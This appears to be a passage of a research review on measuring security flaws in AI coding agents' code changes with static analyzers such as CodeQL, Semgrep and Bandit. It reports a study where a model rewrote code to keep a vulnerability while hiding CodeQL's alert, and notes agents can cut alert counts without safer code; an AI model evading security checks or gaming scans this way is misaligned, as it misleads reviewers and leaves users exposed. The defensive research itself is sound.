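Another option is to skip the baseline scan and search only the lines that a pull request added, which leaves no alerts to match between scans. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five agents this way, using text patterns for eight types of weakness. But a diff usually shows a function moved to another file as deleted lines and added lines, so this method can attribute old weaknesses to the agent that moved the code.

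### Alerts on lines the agent did not touch

A filter that keeps only alerts on changed lines removes many matching errors. In the Java example, it would discard the false new alerts on lines 207 and 209 because nobody had edited those lines. But it also discards alerts on unedited lines that the agent's change made dangerous, which can be in another file.

Suppose the web application has a function, `clean_name`, in `validators.py` that escapes the file name with `shlex.quote` before the upload handler puts it into a command. An analyzer that accepts `shlex.quote` as a sanitizer reports nothing. A user then complains about stray quotation marks in file names, and the agent fixes this by deleting the escaping. Visitors can now run commands on the server. The analyzer reports the flaw at the call to `subprocess.run` in the utilities file, which the agent never opened. In the notation for differential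 scans, |N| is 1 but |N ∩ L| is 0.

The filter can also discard an alert that the agent added. If the agent adds a sixth `shell=True` call with the same text as the five old ones, the matching software may pair the alert on the agent's call with one of the old alerts. An alert on an old line is then left unmatched and counted as new, and the filter removes it because the line is old. The researcher correctly counts one new alert before filtering but zero afterwards.

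Developers of security review tools have also had to deal with effects outside the diff. The system in *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) starts from the functions that a pull request changed and collects their callers, the functions they call and other code that uses the same data. It also looks for similar places that should have the same protection. A language model assesses the change only after these steps. In the quoting example, this search would find the upload handler.

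*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) instructs three of its reviewing agents to report security problems "introduced or made reachable by the change", but only in changed files. A language model can follow this instruction by describing the deleted escaping as a problem in `validators.py`. A static analyzer usually can't move its alert to a changed file, because the rule determines where the alert appears.

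Researchers who use a filter could therefore publish two counts, one for new alerts on changed lines and one for new alerts elsewhere. The second count will include both matching errors and alerts that the agent's change caused on lines it didn't edit. For alerts from taint analysis, researchers can start to separate the two by checking whether the path from source to sink passes through a function that the agent changed.

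### Choosing the version to compare with

The choice of baseline can change the result even if the matching is perfect. Suppose a project's main line has five alerts, a to e, when an agent starts a branch. The agent's first commit adds alert f, and its second removes f and adds g. Meanwhile, another developer fixes a and b on the main line and adds h.

| Comparison | New alerts | Removed alerts |
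|---|---|---|
| Agent's last commit with the branch point | g | None |
| Each of the agent's commits with its parent | f, g | f |
| Agent's last commit with the current main line | a, b, g | h |

Rabbi and colleagues used the branch point as the baseline, which gives the lasting effect of the pull request. Liu and colleagues compared each commit with its parent, which also counts f, even though f never reached the project's users.

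Comparing the branch with the current main line attributes a and b to the agent and also credits it with removing h, which it never saw.

*How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) uses the commit at the head of the branch when the pull request opened as its baseline. It compares this with the last commit in the request and also scans the commits in between. If the baseline comes from the main branch, it can include other people's work from after the agent branched off. This will rarely matter when an agent opens its pull request within minutes, but it matters more if a person works with the agent for a week before opening the request.

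Merges can make another developer's changes look like the agent's. Suppose the agent merges the main line into its branch. Comparing the merge commit with the agent's previous commit would show h as new and a and b as removed, although the other developer made all three changes. Comparing it with the original branch point has the same problem. The solution is to compare it with the latest commit that the branch and the main line share, which after the merge is the updated main line. Li and Yang avoided the problem by excluding commits with more than one parent.

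A researcher can also merge the pull request into a copy of the main line and compare the result with the main line just before the merge. In the example, this comparison gives only g, the correct answer. It can also reveal flaws that neither branch had alone. If the agent adds a page that accepts text from visitors, while another developer changes a shared function so that it passes text to a shell, the vulnerability exists only after the merge. Counting it against the agent alone would be arbitrary, because each of them wrote only part of it.

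### Which files belong to the change

Agents often leave behind files that nobody meant to ship. For example, OpenHands may write a script called `reproduce.py` to trigger the bug it is fixing and never delete it, so the script ends up in the agent diff even though it isn't part of the fix.

Sajadi and colleagues have published two versions of their paper, *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, and treated these files differently in each. After the vote between tools, OpenHands had 195 candidate vulnerabilities:

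| | Candidates |
|---|---:|
| In test files | 12 |
| In scripts for reproducing the bug | 35 |
| In other auxiliary files | 75 |
| Rejected on review for other reasons | 29 |
| Confirmed | 44 |

The first version excluded only the test files and reproduction scripts, which left 148 vulnerabilities. The current version also excluded the other auxiliary files and added a manual review of the remaining candidates, which left 44. The patches were the same in both versions. Excluding more files removed 75 (72%) of the 104 vulnerabilities that were dropped, and manual review removed the other 29.

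The number of affected issues fell much less, from 15 to 11. Leftover files tend to come in large groups from a few runs, so this decision affects counts of issues or pull requests less than counts of alerts.

Excluding leftover files makes sense when studying whether agents make the finished software less secure, since nobody runs `reproduce.py` on a server. But a password in such a script is exposed as soon as someone publishes the repository, even if the script never runs. Reviewers also have to find these files and ask for their removal, so a researcher studying how much work review takes should probably count them.

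Size limits have a similar effect. *Not All Agents Are Equal* excludes diffs with more than 5,000 added lines. That rule would exclude the OpenHands diff of more than 500,000 lines, which is the clearest example of an agent getting out of control. A limit is reasonable because one such diff can dominate an average, but the number of diffs excluded for each agent is then an important result.

The stage at which researchers collect the code also matters. Sajadi and colleagues used the agents' patches before anyone had reviewed them, but took the developers' code from the final files of merged pull requests. Reviewers may already have caught some of the developers' mistakes, which could explain part of the gap between Llama and the developers. For a fairer comparison, researchers could use the first commit of each developer's pull request, or have people review the agents' patches too.

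### Who wrote the lines

In public repositories, researchers have to rely on traces the agent leaves to tell whether it wrote the code. Liu and colleagues looked for account names such as `copilot-swe-agent[bot]`, email addresses such as `noreply@anthropic.com`, author names such as "Cursor Agent", and "Co-authored-by" lines in commit messages.

To test these rules, two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 commits. The repository for one commit was no longer available, and they confirmed the AI tool's involvement in the other 99. But they relied on the same account details and commit messages that the rules use, so the check shows that the software applied the rules correctly, but not how many of the lines in each commit the AI wrote.

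A commit from an agent's own account is fairly strong evidence that the agent wrote the code. A co-author line is weaker evidence, because a person may have rewritten half of the agent's work, or asked for help with only one function, before making the commit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their commits mix human and AI contributions. In their hysteria2 example, they describe the later commit that removed `shell=True` both as a Copilot-assisted fix and as a human developer's work, and both descriptions may well be right.

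Mixed authorship is a bigger problem for pull requests, which can stay open for weeks while several people add commits. In the study of security smells by Sakib and colleagues, people had added about two-thirds of the genuine passwords and keys in the agents' pull requests. A researcher who compared only the start and end of each request would have attributed all of them to agents. Scanning each commit separately helps if people and agents commit under their own names, but it no longer works if the project squashes pull requests, combining all the commits in each request into one before merging.

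AI-written commits that carry no trace of the AI can be mistaken for human ones, which makes comparisons with people difficult. Liu and colleagues had no human comparison group for this reason. The more AI-written commits a "human" sample contains, the more it hides any difference between the two groups. Suppose that 4% of AI-written commits and 2% of human ones add a weakness, and that 30% of the "human" sample is AI-written. The sample's rate would then be 2.6%, and the AI would appear about 1.5 times as likely to add a weakness instead of twice as likely.

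Differences between tools are also hard to interpret. If one company's agent commits from its own account and another's usually appears as a co-author, the first sample will contain a higher proportion of AI-written code. Publishing separate results for each kind of trace would show whether this affects the comparison.

### Weaknesses copied from nearby code

Even when an agent clearly wrote an unsafe line, the repository's existing code may have influenced the agent. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* by giving agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the existing code was.

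Their more realistic experiment used 20 known memory errors from five C and C++ projects. For each error, they removed the surrounding code and described what it should do, without mentioning the security problem. They then found similar code elsewhere in the project and prepared two copies of the repository. The similar code included the necessary protection, such as an input length check, in only one copy. After an agent filled in the missing code, they used a proof of vulnerability for the original error to check whether the agent had recreated it. Each agent attempted each task five times in each copy.

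All five models did much worse when the surrounding code was insecure. The share of attempts that compiled and withstood the attack was 25 to 49 percentage points lower, and 35.4 points lower on average. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped the most, from 91% to 42%.

Sun and colleagues found a much smaller effect when agents didn't need the existing code. The agents built a new web application in a folder next to several finished ones. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 points compared with no neighbours, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. Insecure neighbours had little consistent effect when their weaknesses were of types that didn't apply to the new application.

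Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents in the C and C++ experiment to explain their vulnerable code, and in 76.5% of cases the agent said it had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. When asked separately to check the code for bugs, the agents found the vulnerability 69.9% of the time. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, but the main result doesn't depend on it, because the two copies of the repository differed only in the similar code.

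The gap between the two copies also depended on the user's instructions. It grew to between 39 and 55 points when Sun and colleagues told the agents to follow the project's style. It was between 11 and 32 points when they warned the agents about copying bugs or gave them a general reminder about security.

Sun and colleagues chose tasks for which the project contained similar code, so their 35-point average is not an estimate for everyday work. An automatic search found such code for only 253 of 804 candidate vulnerabilities. The experiment also had no human participants, and developers, who copy from nearby code too, may do so as often as agents do.

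A weakness that an agent copied is still new, and the agent's change introduced it. But how many weaknesses an agent copies depends partly on the repositories it works in. Suppose agent A is popular with maintainers of old projects full of unsafe calls, and agent B is popular with people starting new projects. A could have a higher flag rate even if both agents would write the same code in the same repository. Giving every agent the same issues in the same repositories, as Sajadi and colleagues did, removes this problem. Researchers studying public pull requests can at least compare agents within the same project, or across projects whose baseline scans show similar numbers of alerts of the same type.

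## How many alerts point to real weaknesses

Even if an alert is new and the agent wrote the flagged line, the code may be harmless. In studies that checked alerts on AI-written code, the share of alerts judged correct ranged from about 11% to 95%. This range comes only partly from differences between the tools. The researchers also used different criteria for a correct alert, and real weaknesses were much more common in some of their test code than in the rest.

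### A hand-labelled set of 1,080 programs

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) provides the most informative check. It used Python programs from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which wrote ten programs for each of 108 tasks and criticized and revised its own code before returning it. The tasks came from a benchmark, and each was designed to provoke one particular weakness, the target CWE. One reviewer read all 1,080 programs and decided whether the target weakness was present. A second reviewer independently judged one program per task, and the two agreed closely (kappa = 0.94).

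The target weakness was present in 39% of the programs. Semgrep flagged 40%, close to the true share, but with a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.54. CodeQL flagged 20%, with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.34. Counting only programs that both tools flagged raised precision to 0.76 but lowered recall to 0.30.

These figures correspond to roughly the following numbers of programs:

| | Semgrep | CodeQL | Both tools |
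|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged, weakness present | 226 | 144 | 126 |
| Flagged, weakness absent | 206 | 72 | 40 |
| Not flagged, weakness present | 195 | 277 | 295 |
| Not flagged, weakness absent | 453 | 587 | 619 |

Semgrep's count of weak programs was nearly right because its 206 false alarms almost cancelled out the 195 weak programs it missed. Firouzi and Ghafari report that 65% of Semgrep's verdicts and 61% of CodeQL's were correct, but their precision and recall figures imply about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, differences too large to come from rounding. By either figure, Semgrep did little better than calling every program secure, which would have been right 61% of the time.

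This matters when a researcher compares two models. Suppose a better model produced the target weakness in only 10% of its programs, and Semgrep still flagged 54% of the weak programs and 31% of the others. Semgrep would then flag about 34% of the better model's programs, compared with 40% of GPT-4o's. The flag rate would fall by only a sixth, even though the better model produced a quarter as many weak programs.

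Precision would also fall, from 52% to about 16%. In general, if π is the share of programs with the weakness, r is recall and f is the share of safe programs that the tool wrongly flags, then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Benchmarks designed to provoke weaknesses have a high rate of real weaknesses (π), so their precision figures are probably too optimistic for everyday agent diffs. The overestimate may be smaller than the formula suggests, because the false-positive rate (f) should also be lower in everyday code, where most changes never touch a shell command or a database query.

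The labels cover only the target weakness. Both tools often reported other types of weakness, and nobody checked whether those alerts were right. A program labelled secure may therefore have a different flaw, and a tool got no credit for finding it.

### Two audits with higher figures

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied whether an attacker could predict the hidden flaws of an AI-written web application from its visible features. They generated 1,050 programs with six models and treated alerts from CodeQL and Semgrep as the true flaws. To test that assumption, an expert reviewed the alerts in a random subset of projects and judged 82% of CodeQL's and 74% of Semgrep's to be correct. Kordonsky and colleagues don't say how many alerts the expert checked, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

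They argue that false alarms do little harm in their study because it compares models instead of counting vulnerabilities. This holds only if precision is similar for every model, and they report just one precision figure per tool.

CodeQL had an even higher precision, 95%, when Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 short programs for *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*. CodeQL had flagged half of the programs, so 19 of those 20 were vulnerable. The 95% confidence interval for the precision is about 76% to 99%.

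The set-up also favoured CodeQL. Each prompt targeted a known weakness type, and the researchers ran only the queries for that type. Earlier researchers had checked the queries by hand on these prompts and reported one false positive and one false negative, which CodeQL's developers fixed.

The same check gave a recall of 90.5%, but only for a sample in which half the programs were flagged. Two of the 20 unflagged programs were vulnerable. CodeQL flagged about 30% of the programs from the unmodified models. With the same error rates, recall for those programs would be about 80%.

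### A figure for Bandit

In *SecDrift* (2026), Bandit flagged 515 AI-written programs, and Semgrep also flagged 363 of them, or 70%. This percentage measures agreement between two tools with many of the same rules. It is not Bandit's precision, which is unknown because nobody established how many of the 515 programs were insecure. *SecDrift* calls its result a flag rate and says that it does not establish exploitability.

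The results of Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, allow an estimate of how many alerts point to real weaknesses. The researchers had models write Python programs for the 73 tasks in the RiskyPy benchmark. A language model then judged whether each program worked and whether it had a vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task.

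In three runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote 211 working programs. Bandit flagged 189 of them at medium severity or higher, and the judge rated 90 of those insecure, a precision of 48%. For Qwen2.5-72B, the judge rated 85 of 139 flagged programs insecure, or 61%. Lunghi and colleagues report these figures for Bandit and Semgrep combined, but Bandit also flagged every working program here that Semgrep flagged.

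They conclude that an alert is barely more likely than chance to mark insecure code, since 46% of all DeepSeek's working programs were insecure. This underrates the analyzers. RiskyPy includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution, and Bandit flagged 90% of DeepSeek's working programs. Even if Bandit had flagged every insecure program, its precision would have been only 51%. Comparing flagged programs with unflagged ones is more useful. Only 6 of the 22 unflagged programs (27%) were insecure, so an alert did carry some information, although 22 programs is a very small sample.

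### What each study accepted as correct

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which compared human and AI-written code across 787,562 functions, used the most lenient standard. An alert was correct if the flagged code matched the pattern described by the rule, so an alert on a `shell=True` call that runs a fixed command would count as correct. The researchers screened a random selection of alerts and found no systematic errors, but they say the screening was not a statistical estimate of precision.

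The strictest standard is a successful attack. Lunghi and colleagues also tested web applications from BaxBench, which has prepared exploits. Semgrep flagged 57 of DeepSeek's 166 working applications, and an exploit succeeded against 22 of those 57 (39%), slightly below the 41% rate for all 166. The 39% may overstate Semgrep's accuracy, because an application counts as insecure if any exploit works, even one unrelated to the alert. It may also understate it, because the prepared exploits may miss some vulnerabilities.

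| | Tool | Precision | Flagged programs checked | Accepted as correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Semgrep | 52% | 432 | Target weakness present |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | 67% | 216 | Target weakness present |
| Kordonsky and colleagues | Semgrep | 74% | Not given | Code fits the CWE definition |
| Kordonsky and colleagues | CodeQL | 82% | Not given | Code fits the CWE definition |
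| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | CodeQL | 95% | 20 | Flaw possible in the code as written |
| Lunghi and colleagues, RiskyPy | Bandit | 48% and 61% | 189 and 139 | Exploitable, according to a language model |
| Lunghi and colleagues, BaxBench | Semgrep | 39% | 57 | Any prepared exploit succeeds |

The programs differ too much between these studies to show how much of the range comes from the standard alone. The SecureVibeBench check is better evidence, because precision for the same Semgrep alerts was about 50% when conditionally risky code counted as a real weakness and about 11% when it didn't.

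Reviewers can also apply the same written standard very differently. To validate their language-model judge, Lunghi and colleagues had two software engineering experts label the same 50 RiskyPy programs, using the definition given to the model. One expert labeled 20 programs insecure and the other labeled 33. They agreed on only 33 of the 50 programs, with a kappa of 0.36. The judge agreed with each expert slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other, so its labels are about as good as an expert's. But Bandit's precision could still change a lot with a stricter or more lenient judge. Reviewers in Firouzi and Ghafari's study probably reached a much higher kappa because they only had to look for one named weakness.

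Testing an attack doesn't always show whether a weakness is real either. Kordonsky and colleagues examined one generated website in more detail and confirmed that it didn't limit repeated login attempts. They also timed a risky regular expression like those in its search feature. It took 6.7 seconds to process an input of 30 characters, compared with 0.07 milliseconds for 10. But they couldn't confirm a suspected database injection because the database wasn't running during the test.

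### The 85.9% figure for AI-written commits

Liu and colleagues counted 22,687 new security alerts in AI-written commits and checked a sample of their results by hand. Two of them independently labelled 99 issues and, after settling their disagreements, judged 85 (85.9%) to be real. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.85).

This figure provides almost no evidence about the precision of security alerts. The researchers drew the sample at random from issues of all kinds and don't mention stratifying it to guarantee a minimum number of each kind. Security alerts made up 4.7% of the issues, so a sample of 99 would contain about five. The 14 false alarms could include all five or none. Even if all five were real, the 95% interval for the precision of security alerts would run from about 57% to 100%.

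Code smells, such as unused variables, make up 89.3% of the issues, so they would have made up most of the sample. A tool can often detect an unused variable from a single file, but whether a file path is dangerous depends on who controls it. The precision for security alerts is therefore probably lower than 85.9%, at least if "real" means that an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Liu and colleagues also report a recall of 100%, but their sample can't be used to measure recall because it includes only issues that a tool had reported. Measuring recall requires looking at code without alerts. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024) describes a suitable design for Bandit, in which researchers chose 15 tasks at random and read all 315 programs that three models had written for those tasks, looking for both missed weaknesses and false alarms.

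A better estimate of precision would not take long. Two rules, one about file paths and one about format strings, account for 59% of the 22,687 security alerts. Reviewing 100 random alerts from each rule, at five minutes per alert, would take about 17 hours and give a usable estimate for most of the alerts.

### How false alarms arise

The simplest cause is a dangerous operation on a value that no attacker can change:

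```python
SERVICE = "photo-worker"
cmd = "systemctl restart " + SERVICE
subprocess.run(cmd, shell=True)
```

Bandit reports this call, but a tool that tracks constants can work out that `cmd` never changes. Tracking the value is harder when it comes from another file or from a configuration object that the program builds at startup.

A second cause is a project's own safety check, which the analyzer may not recognize:

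```python
def check_name(name):
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[A-Za-z0-9_]+\.png", name):
        raise ValueError("invalid file name")
    return name

run_command("convert " + check_name(name) + " photo.pdf")
```

The regular expression allows only letters, digits and underscores before `.png`, so a semicolon can't reach the shell. A taint analyzer can determine this only by interpreting the expression and checking it against the characters that are special to a shell. Otherwise it treats the output of `check_name` as tainted and reports the call. A project can often add its functions to the analyzer's list of sanitizers, but a researcher who scans thousands of repositories is unlikely to do this for each one.

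Trusting every project's checks would cause the opposite error, missing real weaknesses. Firouzi and Ghafari describe code by GPT-4o that used a regular expression to allow redirects only to `example.com`. Neither analyzer flagged the code, but an address containing `example.com@evil.com` might pass this check. A browser would treat the part before the @ sign as a user name and go to `evil.com`.

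Hashing raises a question of purpose instead of data flow:

```python
def cache_key(image):
    return hashlib.md5(image).hexdigest()
```

When a program uses MD5 only to give a cached image a short name, a rule that matches the call reports it just as it would in a login function. Since version 3.9, Python has let programmers add `usedforsecurity=False` to such a call, and Bandit then doesn't report it. An agent that adds this argument will get fewer alerts than one that doesn't, even if their programs are equally safe.

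*SecReason* (2026), a study of how models react to security warnings, deliberately created an extreme version of this problem. It applied a custom rule, which flags any use of Python's `hashlib` module, to a task that required hashing, so every correct solution would trigger an alert.

In C, many false alarms come from not knowing how large a value can be. Sun, Zhang and colleagues give an example much like this one:

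```c
char text[100];
double share = rand() / (double) RAND_MAX;
sprintf(text, "%.2f", share);
```

`sprintf` writes the number into `text` without checking whether it fits. A large `double` can take more than 300 digits to print, which would overflow the 100 bytes. But `share` is always between 0 and 1, so the program writes four characters and a terminating byte. CodeQL reported a possible overflow in the original because the query did not account for that range.

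### When an agent acts on false alarms

Some alerts conflict with what the user asked for. BaxBench requires the model's web server to listen on the address `0.0.0.0`, which allows connections from other machines, because the test software could not otherwise reach it. A Semgrep rule flags this setting. Lunghi and colleagues showed such alerts to models while the models were writing the code. In 79 of 83 cases, the model removed the required setting, although the prompt included an instruction to put the task first.

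One way of showing DeepSeek the alerts reduced the share of its applications that were flagged from 34.1% to 3.6%. The share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and withstood the exploits fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Counting only alerts would show a large improvement and leave out both of these declines.

Counting alerts also overstated the benefit on RiskyPy, where alerts conflicted less with the tasks. The same method raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and had no alerts from 10.0% to 57.1%, but the share that worked and were secure, according to the judge, rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%. Across all the models and methods that used an analyzer on this benchmark, the share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but security improved significantly in only two. An agent that runs Semgrep before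 submitting its work can therefore have far fewer new Semgrep alerts than another agent even if its code isn't much safer.

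## What static analyzers miss

An agent's diff can contain a serious vulnerability without triggering any new alerts. Most rules detect dangerous code, such as a call with `shell=True`, or untrusted data flowing into such a call. They can miss a vulnerability caused by a missing check, or one where the data takes a path that the analyzer can't follow.

### Flaws with nothing to match

Suppose an agent adds a delete button to the web application for images:

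```python
@app.post("/images/<int:image_id>/delete")
@login_required
def delete_image(image_id):
    image = db.get_or_404(Image, image_id)
    db.session.delete(image)
    db.session.commit()
    return redirect("/images")
```

Anyone with an account can delete other people's images by changing the number in the address, because the function never checks who owns the image. The CWE catalogue lists this flaw as CWE-862, missing authorization. No line here is dangerous by itself. To report the flaw, an analyzer would need the information that only an image's owner may delete it. The project's developers could write a rule that requires an ownership check in every such function, but a researcher who scans thousands of repositories can't write one for each.

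*CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (Majumdar, 2026) collects 15 serious vulnerabilities from Python projects, three of which involved a missing check. In one project, more than 200 addresses lacked a permission check. Bandit reported only a hardcoded key, at low severity, and this counted as a detection. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes a live website that logged visitors in without checking a password. The code contained a comment marking the check as something to add later.

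An agent can also delete a safeguard that was already there. Suppose a user complains that large images won't upload, and the agent makes this change:

```diff
 def save_upload(file):
-    if file.size > MAX_SIZE:
-        abort(413)
     store(file)
```

Anyone can now fill the server's disk, but a static analyzer may raise no alert before or after the change. By contrast, deleting the `shlex.quote` call in the earlier example opened a path that CodeQL looks for.

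In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had language models revise small programs ten times. When asked to simplify one program, a model deleted a function called `validate_user_input`, and neither Semgrep nor CodeQL reported anything new. The analyzers may have been right, because the program still sent values to the database separately from the commands, which prevents SQL injection. In a clearly worse case, a model that was asked for an administrator shortcut added a way around the permission checks, and Semgrep did not report that either.

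In one version of the experiment, the researchers rejected every revision that added a Semgrep alert. No program ended up with more serious flaws by Semgrep's count. But a language model that compared each program's first and last versions found more security problems in the last version in 20.8% of runs, compared with 12.5% without the Semgrep check. Chen, Bian and colleagues suggest that passing the scan encouraged larger, riskier changes. The percentages fit about 20 and 12 runs out of 96, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that blocking new alerts prevented these problems.

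Flawed business logic is even harder to express as a general rule. Suppose the application charges one credit for each page it converts:

```python
pages = int(request.form["pages"])
user.credits -= pages
```

If a program deducts one credit for each page it converts, a visitor who asks to convert −100 pages receives 100 credits. Parsing the input as an integer is a good defence against command injection, and the subtraction is ordinary arithmetic. Only someone who knows what credits are for would notice that the program should reject a negative number of pages.

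The agent may also write a good protection and never connect it:

```python
def limit_logins():
    if too_many_attempts(request.remote_addr):
        abort(429)
```

Flask, the framework this application uses, runs the function before each request only if the program registers it, for example with `app.before_request(limit_logins)`. Without that line, an attacker can keep guessing passwords, even though a reviewer skimming the diff will see a sensible limit on login attempts. DryRun Security, which sells a code review tool, had three agents build two applications each. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026), every codebase defined a rate limit, but no agent connected it. The vendor's test illustrates the mistake but doesn't estimate how often agents make it.

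Sometimes the agent applies a protection in only some of the places that need it. Deng and colleagues found an application that checked for a secret key on a new group of addresses but not on 11 older ones.

### Paths that the analyzer loses

Even for command injection, which analyzers cover well, an agent can add a flaw without a new alert. Suppose the utilities file already contains `run_command`, and the agent adds this code to the upload handler:

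```python
from nametools import tidy

name = tidy(request.files["image"].filename)
run_command("convert " + name + " photo.pdf")
```

The `tidy` function in the invented package `nametools` removes extra spaces but leaves semicolons alone, so a visitor can run commands on the server. Bandit and Semgrep's pattern rule report the `shell=True` line in `run_command` both before and after the change, so that alert isn't new. CodeQL could report the new path, but only if it has a summary of how data passes through `tidy`. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) explains that taint analyzers usually don't read the code of outside libraries and rely on hand-written summaries of each function instead.

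An analyzer's summary of a library can also be incomplete. Cao and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite functions in vulnerable JavaScript packages so that the flaw remained but CodeQL's alert disappeared. With three attempts per case, the model succeeded for 26.2% of 172 reported paths. Most successes exploited gaps in CodeQL's treatment of libraries it covers. The alert never disappeared when the same model tidied up the same functions without being told about it, so ordinary editing seems unlikely to hide a flaw that CodeQL already reports. The risk is probably higher when an agent keeps editing until the scan is clean, although the model that removed alerts in this experiment had been asked to do so.

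Scanning only the files that a change touched can also miss vulnerabilities. If the agent adds a page in `bulk.py` that passes visitors' file names to `run_command` in `utils.py`, a scan of `bulk.py` alone includes the web request but not the shell command.

*Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) reports a recall of 6.3% for command injection when static analysis was run on only part of the code. A full scan might also have missed some of those flaws. In Majumdar's collection, Semgrep and Bandit detected 2 of the 15 vulnerabilities when run on the commits that contributed to them, and 4 when run on the last version before the fix. These rates are low partly because Majumdar chose vulnerabilities that had built up over several harmless-looking commits.

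### Attacking code that passed the scan

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) tried to measure how often code without alerts is exploitable. They use "static-pass dynamic-fail" for code that passes a static scan but fails when attacked.

The sample contained 1,355 Python files from three collections. RedCode, which tests how agents handle risky code, supplied 810. CyberNative, a set of vulnerable programs written by language models, supplied 424, and SecurityEval, a benchmark of programming tasks that involve security, supplied 121. Bandit or Semgrep raised alerts in 701 files, leaving 654 with none.

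A small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, then read each of the 654 files five times. It could search the web, and it had to look up the official definition of a weakness type before reporting it. A suspected weakness became a candidate if the model reported it in at least three of the five readings, which gave 394 candidates in 235 files.

For each candidate, a second agent based on the same model wrote programs to exploit the weakness and ran them in an isolated container with no network access. Path traversal, for example, counted only if the program reached a file it should not have been able to reach. The agent examined each candidate five times, and three successes confirmed it.

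| Result | Candidates |
|---|---:|
| Confirmed | 120 |
| Partly confirmed | 20 |
| Not triggered | 208 |
| Inconclusive | 46 |

The 120 confirmed weaknesses were in 83 of the 654 files (12.69%). Including partial confirmations raises this to 95 files (14.53%).

Nearly half of the confirmed weaknesses involved excessive use of resources (27) or weak random numbers (29). The agent confirmed every weak-randomness candidate, but Pourleyli and colleagues note that it often only had to show that the generator was not designed for cryptography. That is much less convincing evidence of a weakness than successfully reading another user's files.

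Five of the confirmed weakness types, including weak password hashing and missing authorization, did not appear in any Bandit or Semgrep result for the collection. Labeling may partly explain this, since one of the five, CWE-338, is a narrower category of weak randomness within CWE-330, which Bandit reported in other files.

The 14.53% figure comes from standalone files, many of them deliberately insecure, so it is not an estimate for agent diffs. RedCode accounted for 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses. In SecurityEval, which is closer to normal programming, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 candidates.

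The same small model also proposed the weaknesses and judged the attacks, and no person checked its verdicts. If the model is wrong about a weakness type, it may report a harmless file and then write a test that appears to confirm the mistake. Repeating the process five times helps with random errors but doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake each time.

The agent may also have missed exploitable files. It never attacked the 419 files for which the model had suggested no weakness. Some of the 208 candidates that it failed to trigger may be exploitable with a better attack, or with a database or network that the container lacked. A stronger model would probably find more. The true number of exploitable files could therefore be higher or lower than 95.

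The 14.53% figure is also not the share of vulnerable files that the analyzers missed. Calculating that share would require knowing how many of the 701 flagged files were vulnerable. If half were vulnerable and the 95 files were the only misses, Bandit and Semgrep together would have missed about 21% of the vulnerable files.

### Checking the misses by hand

In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) manually reviewed a random sample of Python code generated by a version of the language model Mistral that was trained to write safer code. They give the sample size as 44, but their published counts add up to 42, of which 21 were vulnerable. They compared their verdicts with those of three static analyzers, including Bearer, and two language models.

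| Tool or model | Vulnerable samples found | Vulnerable samples missed | Safe samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeQL | 2 | 19 | 0 |
| Bearer | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Bandit | 3 | 18 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The analyzers missed 12 to 19 of the 21 vulnerable samples. The language models missed almost none, but only because they called nearly everything vulnerable. Llama flagged all 42 samples, so its verdicts didn't distinguish the vulnerable ones from the rest. Qwen reported that one program leaked sensitive information through its logs, but the program wrote no logs. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be much more accurate.

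CodeQL's recall here is 10%, far below the 34% that Firouzi and Ghafari measured. With only 21 vulnerable samples, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 29%. Short functions also put CodeQL at a disadvantage, because it doesn't treat a function's parameters as network input.

The researchers may also have defined vulnerabilities broadly. Elsewhere in their study, they describe a function that runs a backup script supplied by the user. They say the function allows command injection because it doesn't check the script for malicious commands, and that CodeQL missed this. But the function is supposed to run the user's script, and doing so is dangerous only if someone untrusted can choose the script. A stricter definition might have led to fewer than 21 vulnerable samples and fewer misses.

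Researchers can study larger samples by starting from known vulnerabilities. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet et al., 2024) ran five analyzers on 815 commits that had contributed to such vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. The analyzers missed 22% of the commits because of gaps in their rules. At least 76% of the warnings in vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability, so some commits counted as detected may have had only irrelevant warnings.

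The same method would work for agents. Researchers could take the 78 cases from Vibe Security Radar, scan each suspected commit and its parent, and count how many of the commits produced a relevant new alert. This would measure recall for disclosed vulnerabilities, but not for undiscovered ones.

### What an audit can add

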